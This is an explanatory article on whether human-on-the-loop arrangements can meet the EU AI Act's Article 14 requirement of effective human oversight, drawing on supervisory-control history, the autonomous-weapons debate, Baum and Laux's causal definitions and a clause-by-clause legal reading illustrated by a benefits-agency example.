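# Can human-on-the-loop oversight meet legal requirements for effective human oversight of AI?

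## What the question is and where the terms come from

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people supervise an AI system closely enough to notice when it goes wrong and respond. Laws increasingly require it. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, no decision takes effect without a person's contribution, such as an approval. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts by default, and a person outside the process can prevent, change or correct what it does. Legislators tend to require effective oversight without choosing between the two, which leaves open whether a human-on-the-loop arrangement meets the requirement.

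In an invented but ordinary case, a benefits agency receives 2,000 claims a day. Its software checks each claim against the eligibility rules and, if the claim fails, sends a refusal letter without waiting for human approval. An official sits at a dashboard that lists the refusals as they go out and has a button to stop the system. Does this official effectively oversee the system?

Over an eight-hour day the software finishes a claim about every 14 seconds, so the official cannot read the files. If each letter goes out immediately and the claimant goes without money from that day, the official can usually only correct a wrong refusal afterwards. If the agency holds the letters overnight, the official can still pull one before it takes effect, that is, before it changes anything for the claimant. Apart from timing, much depends on whether the official knows the rules well enough to recognise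 a wrong refusal, and whether pressing the button means explaining a day's backlog to an annoyed manager.

The agency needs an answer to comply with the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The Act sorts systems into four classes of risk (minimal, limited, high and unacceptable), and most of its duties apply to the high-risk class, as Corrêa and Mönig (2024) explain in their *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification*. High-risk systems are those subject to the Act's strictest requirements, including human oversight. They include software that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee such systems effectively while they are in use. For most breaches of the Act, a company risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover.

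Responsibility is shared between the provider, the company that develops the software and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the agency that uses it under its own authority. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a paper on the vocabulary of human involvement, adopt both roles from the Act because each has its own timescale. The provider is responsible for the system from its first deployment until its retirement. During that period, the deployer sets the system up, uses it and inspects the results in repeated, shorter cycles. The official at the dashboard works for the deployer but uses a screen and a stop button that the provider designed.

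An agency could avoid the difficulty by having a person approve every refusal, if it could afford to. At ten minutes a claim, reviewing 2,000 claims a day would take about 333 hours of work, or more than forty full-time officials, and much of the saving that justified the software would disappear. With AI agents, speed is an obstacle as well as cost. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many actions of its own, such as planning, using tools and sending messages. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents produce intermediate steps faster than their users can meaningfully review them. Users who must approve one request after another develop "approval fatigue", the paper's term for continuing to approve requests while no longer paying close attention to them.

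Organisations may instead be tempted to seat someone at a screen and call that oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces privacy law within the EU's own institutions, warned in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes, and that organisations should not use the human to deflect accountability. Wagner, in *Liable, but Not in Control*, coined the term "quasi-automation" for systems that are fully automatic except for a person who rubber-stamps the decisions. Even a diligent official can become a rubber stamp, without anyone intending it, through automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The claimant is then no safer than under full automation, and the official can be blamed for the system's mistakes.

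### Supervisory control

The idea of a person who directs a machine without operating it is several decades older than the present laws. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it under the name "supervisory control". A standard starting point is Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The study introduced a widely used scale of ten levels of automation, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator. The levels around the middle include a computer that acts once the operator approves and one that acts unless the operator stops it in time.

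A mechanical arm that MIT researchers were programming in those years illustrates the supervisor's work. An operator who wanted a nut off a bolt placed the arm on the nut, recorded the position and entered a short list of commands: grip, turn half a circle, pull. If the arm met resistance when it pulled, the nut was still on the thread and the program went back to turning. The operator pressed a button and watched, and could take over by pulling on the control stick or halt everything with a stop button.

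Sheridan divided this work into five functions: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. The supervisor decides what the machine should do and when, gives it instructions, watches it carry them out, steps in when something goes wrong, and uses the experience to plan better next time. An early version of the list, with "instructing" in place of "teach", appears in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the record of a workshop of nine experts. The participants compared the supervisor to the head of an office, who gives general directions that the staff turn into detailed actions and receives summaries in return. Their simplest example was a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors.

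The functions also differ in when they happen. Watching and making small adjustments form a loop that repeats at very short intervals. Intervening leads to new instructions after a longer delay, and learning leads back to planning after an even longer one. On this account, a supervisor does part of the job before the machine starts and part of it after the machine has finished. The official at the dashboard performs only two of the five functions, monitoring and intervening. Someone else at the agency or the software company set the rules for refusals, and perhaps nobody is responsible for learning from the refusals that turned out to be wrong.

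Sheridan's list describes a job but sets no standard for doing it well. The experts of 1984 thought nobody yet understood how best to divide tasks between people and computers or how errors arise between the two, though industry and government were adopting the technology anyway. They also recognized that a supervisor of a complex system cannot be aware of everything that happens in it, and may be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even when the information is available.

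### Autonomous weapons

The distinction between "in" and "on" the loop took its sharpest form in the debate over weapons. In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which makes the case for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, the organisation and its partners at Harvard Law School sorted robotic weapons into three groups:

- Human-in-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only on a human command.
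- Human-on-the-loop weapons do both by themselves, under an operator who can override them.
- Human-out-of-the-loop weapons do both without any human input or interaction.

The US Air Force had already announced a move from the first group towards the second. It said humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions.

Human Rights Watch also counted an on-the-loop weapon as effectively out of the loop where supervision is very limited, a qualification that anticipates the present argument about AI law. Its best example is the C-RAM, a gun that the US Army first deployed at bases in Iraq in 2005 to shoot down incoming rockets and mortar shells. An Army publication described an operator who certifies the target, which sounds like approval and would put the operator in the loop. Peter Singer, a specialist on robotic warfare whom Human Rights Watch quoted,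 described the same operator as having only a veto, which would put the operator on the loop. But he also said the operator had half a second to use the veto and little inclination to overrule the machine, which in practice leaves the operator out of the loop.

Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban, and a broad definition of full autonomy suited its case. The C-RAM is also an extreme example, because its operator can't take longer to decide while a shell is in flight, whereas a benefits agency can hold a letter overnight. But with or without weapons, a formal power to override helps only as far as the person has the time and judgement to use it.

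Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) notes that the US Defense Department's 2012 directive uses the term "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" for what campaigners called a human-on-the-loop weapon. The directive classes these as a type of autonomous weapon system, so a weapon with a human supervisor still counts as autonomous.

### The European guidelines of 2019

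The loop terms entered European AI policy through the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission had appointed as an independent adviser. The group wrote the Commission's non-binding *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Human agency and oversight is the first of the guidelines' seven requirements, and the group named three ways an organisation might achieve oversight.

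The group defined human-in-the-loop as the capability for humans to intervene in every decision cycle of the system, but added that in many cases this is "neither possible nor desirable". Human-on-the-loop is the capability for humans to intervene during the system's design cycle and to monitor its operation. Human-in-command is the capability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it in any situation. A person in command may decide not to use the system, set how much discretion its human users keep, or ensure that somebody can override its decisions.

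These definitions differ from those in the weapons debate. The group's human-in-the-loop requires only that a person can intervene in each cycle. Read literally, it would cover an official who may stop any refusal but need not approve one, whereas Human Rights Watch would have placed that official on the loop. The power to override a decision, which is all that human-on-the-loop means in the weapons debate, appears in the guidelines under human-in-command. The group's human-on-the-loop also covers the design stage, when a person shapes what the system may do before it does anything. This last difference is the most useful because it means that as early as 2019 the EU's own advisers took on-the-loop oversight to include something close to Sheridan's planning and teaching, not just watching a screen.

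The group held that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance the system needs. This principle is sensible, but an agency cannot use it to work out how much extra testing makes up for a given loss of oversight. The AI Act followed five years later, and its Article 14 does not contain the loop terms.

### Two questions

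Usage has remained loose since then. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) gives the common meaning of "on the loop" as supervision by people who intervene only when necessary. "In the loop" is harder to define. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to three fields: aviation, where the human prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential acts; and machine learning, where the human supplies feedback that the system learns from. Baum and Laux observe that computer scientists apply the phrase both to an annotator who labels training examples and to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. The process requires the annotator's work, whereas the manager may never take part in a decision.

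Which arrangement a rule permits and whether that arrangement works in practice are separate questions, but loose wording makes them easy to confuse. Rules differ on what they permit. Lawyers widely read Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, as requiring a person to take part in certain decisions, whereas Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 of the AI Act calls for a structurally different kind of involvement. As for whether an arrangement works, Baum and Laux think effective oversight typically requires the overseer to be in the right position, but that this is never enough without the capacities, information and authority to use that position.

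The answers can differ in either direction. The official at the dashboard may hold a position that the law allows and still miss nearly every wrongful refusal. A colleague who examines a sample of old refusals each week, reopens the bad ones and has the software corrected may spare claimants more harm than a third official who clicks "approve" 2,000 times a day. But only the third official could possibly satisfy a rule that requires a human decision in every case.

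## The difference between being in the loop and being on the loop

Baum and Laux define being in the loop and being on the loop by what the process would produce if the person contributed nothing, regardless of where the person sits or how closely they pay attention. Suppose the official who approves every refusal and the official at the dashboard both go home at noon. The approver's letters stop, because the software cannot send one without a click, while the dashboard official's letters keep going out all afternoon.

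They define a person as in the loop of a decision process if and only if no run of the process can effectively generate a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if and only if every default run, meaning one in which nobody outside the process intervenes, effectively generates a decision, and in some possible run the person steps in and prevents, modifies or overrides that decision or the process itself. Both definitions also require that the person hold the role because of this causal fact.

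Baum and Laux compare a person in the loop to a gate, which stops the process until somebody opens it, and a person on the loop to a switch, which somebody can use to redirect the process as it runs.

The definitions cover every way a process could run, so a single output may not show which arrangement produced it. If the dashboard official pulls one letter, the claimant avoids a refusal only because the official acted, which makes the official as necessary to that outcome as any approver. Baum and Laux therefore describe an on-the-loop person who intervenes as in the loop for that outcome but still on the loop for the process. An approver is necessary for every output, while the dashboard official is necessary only for the outputs they change.

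### Levels 5 and 6 of the older scale

Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation contains the same difference. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it in time. The scale treats this as one more step towards automation, like the step from level 4, where the computer only suggests an option, to level 5. But the step to level 6 is causally different in kind, because up to level 5 nothing happens without the person, while from level 6 onwards the computer acts by itself and the person can at most stop or correct it.

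An official could have the same screen and the same sixty seconds per claim at either level. If the official does nothing, the system's decision takes effect at level 6 but not at level 5. A distracted official therefore leaves a queue of undecided claims at level 5, but at level 6 lets through refusals that nobody has read. Claimants may go without money while they wait, but the agency can at least see the queue.

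Some systems can switch between in-the-loop and on-the-loop oversight with a change of setting. Singh and Szajnfarber (2023), systems engineers at George Washington University, give the example of Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if the operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator overrides it.

Baum and Laux object that levels of automation measure how much the machine does rather than what the human contribution causes. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) had already criticised the scale for a different reason. It runs along a single line from human control to computer autonomy, so every step towards automation is a step away from control. He put the automation of a system and the control people have over it on two separate dimensions, and proposed that designers aim for high levels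 of both, which is impossible on a single line.

### Hard cases

An official who must click "approve" on every refusal, and does so without reading, is in the loop, because the definition requires only a necessary contribution and the click is one. Baum and Laux accept this result, since their two definitions describe only causal positions.

An official who watches and deliberately does nothing is harder to classify. If the official sees a refusal letter go out, judges it correct and leaves it alone, they have made a decision in the ordinary sense. Causally, though, they are still on the loop, because the letter would have gone out anyway. The same holds for an optional "confirm" button, because Baum and Laux count confirming an otherwise autonomous process as a corrective act, just like a veto. Someone is on the loop because of what they could do, whether or not they do it. A log that shows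 no interventions for a month is therefore equally consistent with a careful official who has good software and an official who stopped looking.

When an agency sends letters in batches, whether an official is in or on the loop depends on what happens if the official does nothing. Suppose the agency holds each day's 2,000 letters overnight. If the letters go out at seven in the morning unless an official pulls them, the official is on the loop, with plenty of time to intervene. If they wait until an official releases the batch, the official is in the loop, even if one click releases all 2,000 and the official has opened only twenty. Automatic release could easily protect claimants better, for instance if the agency used the money it saved to have more files read.

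Whether a person is in the loop or on the loop can differ from one function of a machine to another, as Baum and Laux show with an imaginary car. The car asks the driver to confirm each lane change, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. It picks its own route around traffic unless the driver objects, so the driver is on the loop for routing. In an emergency, it brakes too fast for anyone to intervene, but Baum and Laux still count the driver as on the loop for braking if the driver can adjust the braking sensitivity in advance.

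Another common arrangement fits neither definition. Suppose the benefits software decides nine in ten claims by itself and refers the rest to an official because its confidence scores for them are low. Across the whole process, the official is not in the loop, because most claims are decided without human input, and not on the loop, because referred claims get no decision until the official acts. The definitions work only if the process is split in two, with the official in the loop for referred claims and either on the loop or out of it for the rest.

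### Choosing where the process ends

If the label depends on how one describes the process, a company might pick the description that gives it the label it wants. Suppose a hiring tool receives 1,000 applications, rejects 900 automatically and passes 100 to recruiters, who approve each of the ten people the company hires. The company can truthfully say that nobody gets a job there without a human decision, but this describes only the process that ends in a hire. For the 900 rejected applications, the process ended automatically, and the recruiters were on the loop only if they could have found and reopened them.

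Baum and Laux acknowledge that the classification depends on what one counts as a single process, but their definitions give no rule for deciding this. The difficulty is familiar in the military debate, where *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military uses of AI, warns that "the loop" can mean anything from a strategic decision to a real-time operational task, and that claims about human involvement mislead unless people specify which loop they mean. *Let Me Take Over*, a paper on systems that pass control back and forth between people and machines, suggests that "loop" may come from control theory, where a system continuously measures its state and adjusts itself. In discussions of AI, the loop can now cover a system's whole life, from development to deployment and beyond, so almost any company has a human somewhere in it.

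A workable rule is to set the boundary of the process at each output that affects somebody. A rejection affects the applicant, so it should be assessed separately, whatever happens to the applicants who get through. The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned along similar lines in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which Baum and Laux cite. The court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision, even though a lender then grants or refuses the loan. A company that sets the boundary at the lender's decision therefore cannot count on a court to accept it.

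This rule leaves the company some freedom, because people can disagree about when an output takes effect. A low score may harm an applicant before anyone formally rejects them, for example if recruiters read the list from the top and stop when they have filled the post. But whether a given output would have come about without the person is a matter of fact, and the company cannot change that fact by renaming the process.

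Some critics distrust the on-the-loop label altogether. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) accuses policymakers of adopting an engineering term to move people further from the systems they are supposed to control. A causal definition cannot establish whether this charge about motives is true, but a clear definition makes such a move easier to spot, because anyone can ask what happens when the person is absent.

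### The argument that oversight is an on-the-loop role

Baum and Laux go further and argue that human oversight in the legal sense is by nature an on-the-loop role.

1. Human oversight consists of supervising and monitoring a running process and intervening in it.
2. A person who does these things stands outside the chain of events that produces the decision. A person whose contribution the chain needs is part of what the overseer oversees.
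3. A person outside a chain that produces decisions by default, who is able to correct it, is on the loop.
4. So an overseer, in the capacity of overseer, is on the loop.

However, not everyone on the loop is an overseer. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and is placed to watch the system consciously and step in when needed, so that the risks the AI causes fall substantially. The dashboard official with half a second to react is on the loop but does not meet this definition, and neither does an untrained one. Baum and Laux admit that "substantially" is hard to define when nobody knows the true level of "safe enough".

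A person can be in the loop and provide no oversight at all. On its wording, the test in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation is whether a human was present in the decision chain, while the test in Article 14 of the AI Act is whether the human was an effective overseer. A good on-the-loop arrangement under Article 14 may therefore protect people better than the in-the-loop arrangement that Article 22 appears to require.

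The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Baum and Laux treat as true by definition, but it does not follow from their own account of an overseer. If every refusal needs approval from a thoroughly trained official who reads each file and withholds approval when the software is wrong, that official monitors consciously, can intervene and reduces the risk, which is everything the definition of an overseer lists. Denying that the official oversees the software requires a separate assumption that overseers stand outside the process. There is a good reason to assume this, since people are poor judges of work they take part in. But that reason supports adding an outsider and does not show that an insider cannot oversee.

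### One person in two roles

The text of Article 14 strengthens the objection. Many high-risk systems only advise a person who makes the decision. Article 14 addresses these systems when it requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on an output, in particular where the system makes recommendations for people to decide on. It also requires that overseers be able to disregard an output, as a decision-maker does with bad advice. For certain biometric systems, it requires people to verify an identification before anyone acts on it, so action depends on their approval. It seems odd to hold that Article 14 requires an on-the-loop role when part of it requires approval.

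Baum and Laux reply that one person can hold both roles. A judge who uses a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending is in the loop for the sentence, because no sentence is passed without the judge. The same judge may also oversee the tool, for example by noticing that its scores are too high for one group of defendants and having the court stop using it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework to which Baum and Laux both contributed, makes the same distinction between a task layer, where people do a job with the AI system, and an oversight layer, where people watch over that job. Each layer consists of roles, so a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool, overrides its errors and reports a pattern of them belongs to both.

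The reply saves the argument, but it also means that no legal text could show the claim to be wrong. Whenever a law appears to treat an approver as an overseer, one can say that the approver also has an on-the-loop role. The reply is also a little strained for biometric verification, because the people who verify an identification reduce the risk precisely by preventing anyone from acting on it until they confirm it. Baum and Laux do say that they are not trying to explicate the Act's own terms. Their claim is safer to read as a proposal about how to use the word "oversight" than as a finding about what Article 14 means.

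The proposal is useful in practice because the two roles need different things. An approver needs time with each file, while an overseer needs to see many files together and have the power to change or stop the system. An agency that gives its approvers one claim at a time has not equipped them to notice that the software has been misreading one type of payslip since Monday.

Holding both roles also creates a conflict of interest. An official who finds the error after approving 300 refusals has to report 300 mistakes of their own. Baum and Laux describe such a person as part of how the system operates, who may lack the critical distance that oversight needs. They grant that the work also brings an engagement and familiarity with the cases that a detached observer would lack.

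They suggest two ways to reduce the problem when no separate person is available to oversee individual decisions. An organisation can add overseers at other levels, such as one who reviews patterns across many decisions and another who checks legal compliance. In Gaube and colleagues' hospital example, radiologists use an AI tool to help them read head scans for bleeding, a senior radiologist audits their decisions, and clinical safety officers monitor whether the tool's performance drifts. Designers can also make the system show where the person's judgement differs from an independent benchmark, which may interrupt automation bias.

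Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring case and found that two formally designated overseers risked leaving the responsibility to each other. For many everyday products, nobody has separated the roles. Mitchell and colleagues point out that companies selling chatbots disclose that their systems make mistakes and recommend that users check the answers. This gives users much of the overseer's role, but few of them are "systematically prepared" in Baum and Laux's sense.

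### Complementary and hybrid judgement

An overseer who stands outside the process may still think in its terms. Baum and Laux therefore add a second distinction, independent of the first. A judgement is complementary when the person could in principle have reached it by other means, so the system only adds information. It is hybrid when the person could not have formed a judgement with that content without the system's way of representing the world. Combining the two distinctions gives four cases, and they offer an example of each.

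| | Complementary | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| **In the loop** | A judge weighs a risk score alongside the facts of the case and the law | A surgeon operates through a display that marks tissue boundaries and risk zones |
| **On the loop** | An operator watches a fleet of warehouse robots through camera feeds and a dashboard | An intensive-care clinician supervises a warning system that has gradually reshaped how the clinician recognises danger |

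The clinician's case is the most troubling of the four for oversight. The warning system sends alerts on its own, and the clinician can override its priorities or adjust its thresholds. But after long use, the clinician has learned from the system what a deteriorating patient looks like, and keeps that idea even when overriding the system. If the system consistently misses one kind of decline, the clinician may have learned to miss it too. Effective oversight requires some ability to assess the system independently, and hybrid judgement erodes that ability.

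Baum and Laux concede that the distinction is one of degree and that nobody yet has a good way to measure it. Even the judge is a doubtful example of independence, since they cite experiments by Green and Chen in which algorithmic risk scores changed people's decisions, sometimes for the worse. The practical worry for an agency is that an official who learned the eligibility rules from the software's explanations may find its wrong refusals convincing, even with time, authority and a working stop button.

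### Rival taxonomies

Singh and Szajnfarber sort the arrangements more finely. They complain in *Preposition Salad* (2025) that inconsistent terms leave it unclear what type of oversight anyone intends. The decision tree in their *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (2025) starts close to where Baum and Laux do, by asking whose action is strictly necessary to complete the loop. If both the human and the AI must act, the human is in the loop. If only the AI must act, the answer depends on who takes the initiative to involve the human and on whether the human has direct access to the controls:

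- A human on the loop decides when to step in and acts on the controls directly.
- A human over the loop decides when to step in but acts indirectly, for example by telling the system to be more cautious.
- A human along the loop waits for the AI to hand over part of the task, then performs it directly.
- A human under the loop also waits for the AI, but helps only indirectly, for example by supplying information.

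The tree classifies the official who receives every tenth claim from the software as along the loop. Baum and Laux's definitions can handle this case only by splitting the process. The tree also has a reversed version for cases in which the human does the work and the AI oversees, as when an ordinary car brakes for an inattentive driver.

More detailed labels haven't produced agreement, though. The survey *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) credits the same five terms to Singh and Szajnfarber but explains "under the loop" as an arrangement in which AI controls or influences human behaviour. A person who answers an AI system's request for information need not be under its control in that sense.

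The more serious disagreement concerns approval. Singh's dissertation, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, treats required approval as one form of direct oversight, alongside passive supervision. Baum and Laux deny that approval in itself is oversight. The dispute is partly about words, but it affects what an organisation has to prove. If approval counts as oversight, an agency might think it has met its duty once it installs an approval button. On Baum and Laux's account, it must also show that somebody is prepared to supervise the system and able to change it. Their account is the better starting point for a law that requires effective oversight, but its advantage comes from the requirement of preparation, which could equally apply to approvers.

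Singh and Szajnfarber also tested whether the arrangement affects results. They simulated a vehicle crossing a mined area, with humans and AI dividing the work of judging which roads were clear and choosing the route. The AI was faster, but the human was more consistent across types of terrain. Changing only how the human took part significantly changed the results, and some arrangements ranked differently on a larger map. The simulated humans followed simple rules. The approver, for instance, trusted the AI a little more after each correct decision and less after hitting a mine. The simulation is therefore evidence that the arrangement alone can affect results, but it doesn't show how real people would perform.

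Baum and Laux keep a single on-the-loop category and divide it by when the person acts:

- In real-time monitoring, a person can intervene before an individual output takes effect.
- In after-the-fact review, a person examines outputs that have taken effect, and corrects how the system behaves in future.
- In anticipatory oversight, a person sets limits, values and hand-back conditions before the system acts, and revises them after inspecting what it did.

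Baum and Laux mention only changes to future behaviour when they describe after-the-fact review. An official who reopens a wrong refusal and repairs the harm also acts after the fact, so it makes sense to include that work in the category.

Other researchers have begun to use this division. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of people who reviewed an AI system periodically, classes its setting as after-the-fact review. The modes are harder to match to the rival labels, because sources use "over the loop" differently. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, identify it with anticipatory oversight. But Singh and Szajnfarber apply it to a person who adjusts a system while it operates or gives it feedback after it has acted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses it to cover both setting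 objectives and reviewing aggregate performance. An agency that reports over-the-loop oversight of its refusals may therefore mean that somebody reads the monthly statistics or that somebody set limits before the software went live, and only the limits could have stopped the first wrong refusal letter.

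## What the EU AI Act and its draft standard require of an overseer

Article 14 mentions neither human-in-the-loop nor human-on-the-loop oversight, so whether the official at the dashboard satisfies it depends on how one reads its few hundred words of general language. Most of the article binds the provider directly and the agency only indirectly. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, keeps the wording the EU adopted in 2024.

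### Article 14 clause by clause

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". Testing before release is therefore not enough. But the phrase doesn't specify when in each decision oversight must happen. An agency may use the software for years, and an official who watches refusals go out and a colleague who reads a sample every Friday both work during that period. The Commission's summary on the same page uses the phrase "during their operation", which sounds closer to live monitoring, but the summary isn't legally binding.

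The period of use also includes nights and weekends if the software runs then. An agency whose software sends refusal letters at three in the morning, when nobody is on duty, has to explain how a person could oversee it then. One answer is to hold the letters until the office opens.

Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to "prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether they arise from the system's intended use or from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters in particular where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on risk management, data and accuracy. The overseer is thus partly a safeguard against errors that good data and testing failed to remove. To prevent a wrongful refusal of a payment, someone has to act before it takes effect. An official who restores the payment two days later can only minimise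 the harm.

Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", but the paragraph gives no scale for judging this. The provider must build the measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In each case, the provider must identify the measures before the system goes on the market.

The provider therefore largely decides when a person at the agency can act. For example, an overnight hold is possible only if the provider builds it into the software or describes it in the instructions.

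Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Three of the abilities concern understanding:

- **Point (a)** covers knowing what the system can and cannot do, and monitoring it well enough to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Many anomalies are visible only across a large number of outputs, for instance when refusals in one district double from one week to the next.
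- **Point (b)** covers remaining aware of automation bias. It has no particular moment.
- **Point (c)** covers interpreting the output correctly. This takes time, so an explanation that needs five minutes' reading is useless to an official who has 14 seconds.

Points (d) and (e) list powers to act. The Act does not define the verbs, but in their ordinary meanings they describe actions taken at different times.

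| Power in Article 14(4) | When a person uses it | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Decide not to use the system | Before it produces an output, or before anyone relies on it | An official takes a complicated claim away from the software and decides it by hand |
| Disregard an output | Before anyone acts on it | An official receives a suggested refusal and ignores it |
| Override an output | Before or as it takes effect | An official turns a refusal into a grant while the letter waits overnight |
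| Reverse an output | After it has taken effect | An official restores a payment that the software stopped last week |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | While it is running | An official presses the stop button |

The stop button must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", which is harder to define for benefits software than for a machine tool. If the button also freezes payments to people who already qualified, pressing it causes the kind of harm the official wanted to avoid. A safer design would stop new refusals and let existing payments continue.

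### Recital 73 and the deployer's duties

An EU law opens with recitals, which explain its purpose and help courts interpret it but create no duties. Recital 73, on human oversight, says that people should be able to oversee how a high-risk system functions, ensure that deployers use it as intended, and address its effects over its lifecycle. This last task extends beyond on-screen oversight at the moment of decision to correcting effects that appear later.

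The recital also states that providers should, where appropriate, include both built-in limits that the system cannot override by itself and a mechanism that helps overseers decide whether, when and how to step in. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), an expert contribution from the German electrical engineering association, says that providers "must" build in the limits. That is stronger than the recital, but it shows how engineers are likely to read it. VDE also turns the duty to help people remain aware of automation bias into a duty to prevent it, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

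The recital's guidance on whether to intervene makes most sense for someone who usually doesn't intervene, so on this point it fits an on-the-loop overseer better than one who approves each decision.

Article 26 sets out the agency's own duties as a deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. An official who has a stop button but expects a reprimand for using it arguably lacks both authority and support. The deployer remains free to organise its own resources and activities when carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated, so it can decide who sits at the dashboard and for how long.

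Article 26 limits that freedom by also obliging deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use. If the instructions require an official to confirm every refusal, the agency must comply, even if Article 14 alone would have allowed lighter oversight. A cautious provider can therefore turn a flexible legal standard into an approval requirement for all its customers. But a manual that recommends occasional checks cannot excuse a provider whose system people cannot effectively oversee.

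The deployer has two further duties after the system has acted. If it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. Such reasons often come from a pattern in past decisions, so meeting this duty depends on somebody reviewing them. The deployer must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. An agency that keeps them for only six months and discovers a fault after eight may be unable to trace the first claimants the fault affected.

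### The argument that on-the-loop oversight is enough

The argument rests on the wording of Article 14, where paragraph 1 concerns systems that people *can* oversee and paragraph 4 lists what the provider must *enable* people to do. Neither paragraph requires anyone to contribute to a decision before it takes effect. An official who can understand, monitor, override and stop the software has the listed abilities, even in a week when they use none of them.

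The list also makes little sense if every high-risk system must wait for approval. "Interrupt" and "reverse" apply most naturally to a system that acts by itself. Point (b) singles out systems that advise human decision-makers, which implies that the paragraph covers other systems too. The Act's definition of an AI system, quoted in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), includes decisions among a system's possible outputs, alongside predictions, content and recommendations. The output that an overseer can override under Article 14 may therefore be a decision the software has already made.

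Paragraph 3 supports the same conclusion, because it requires oversight to be commensurate with a system's level of autonomy. The legislators evidently expected high-risk systems to differ in how far they act alone. Even if "commensurate" means stricter oversight for more autonomous systems, requiring approval of every output would be self-defeating as a general rule, because a system that waits for each approval has lost most of the autonomy that was supposed to justify the strict measure. Such approval may still be right for some dangerous uses.

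For remote biometric identification, paragraph 5 generally forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two people have separately verified it. This shows that the legislators knew how to require human involvement before a system's output is acted on. They introduced the rule with the words "in addition", which suggests that the ordinary measures do not already include it. It would therefore be surprising if paragraph 4 implied a general duty of prior approval that only the special case made explicit. The inference is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes spell out in one place what they take for granted elsewhere.

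This argument does not depend on Baum and Laux's definition of an overseer. Even if a good approver counts as an overseer, paragraphs 1 to 4 do not require every overseer to be an approver.

### Objections from the wording

Point (d) requires that an overseer be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to set its output aside. A critic can argue that nobody can decide about a situation they have never seen, and that an official who has 14 seconds per claim sees almost none of them. The natural reply is that the power to intervene in any case doesn't imply a duty to examine every case, just as an auditor may open any company file without having to open them all.

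The reply is right about the grammar, but the agency must still show that the official can single out one claim. A button that only stops the whole system is not enough. The agency must also show that something brings doubtful claims to the official's attention, such as an alert, a random sample or a telephone call from the claimant, because the official cannot use the power in practice without knowing which claims are doubtful.

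It is harder to say whether a power to reverse is enough by itself, because point (d) joins the powers with "or". Suppose the agency sends every letter immediately and lets officials reopen any refusal later. It might argue that being able to reverse an output is enough to meet the words "disregard, override or reverse". But a rule that enables somebody to do one thing or another normally leaves the choice to that person. A ticket valid on trains or buses, for example, should be accepted on both. On this reading, officials need the earlier options as well, unless the words "as appropriate and proportionate" excuse the provider from offering them.

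Point (e) is a bigger obstacle to an agency that relies entirely on later review. It requires power over the system while it is running, which a reviewer does not have if they read old refusals once a month and cannot have the software halted. The agency could fix this by giving the reviewer, or somebody else, a way to stop the software, without making anyone approve individual claims.

Another objection rests on the word "effectively". An official with too little time to catch an error, like the C-RAM operator, has the power to intervene but cannot use it in practice. The objection is sound, but it is not a reason to require officials to approve each decision instead, because an official who approves 2,000 claims a day at 14 seconds each is no more effective than one who only monitors them. Whichever arrangement the agency chooses must meet the requirement, and the agency needs evidence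 of how people perform in it.

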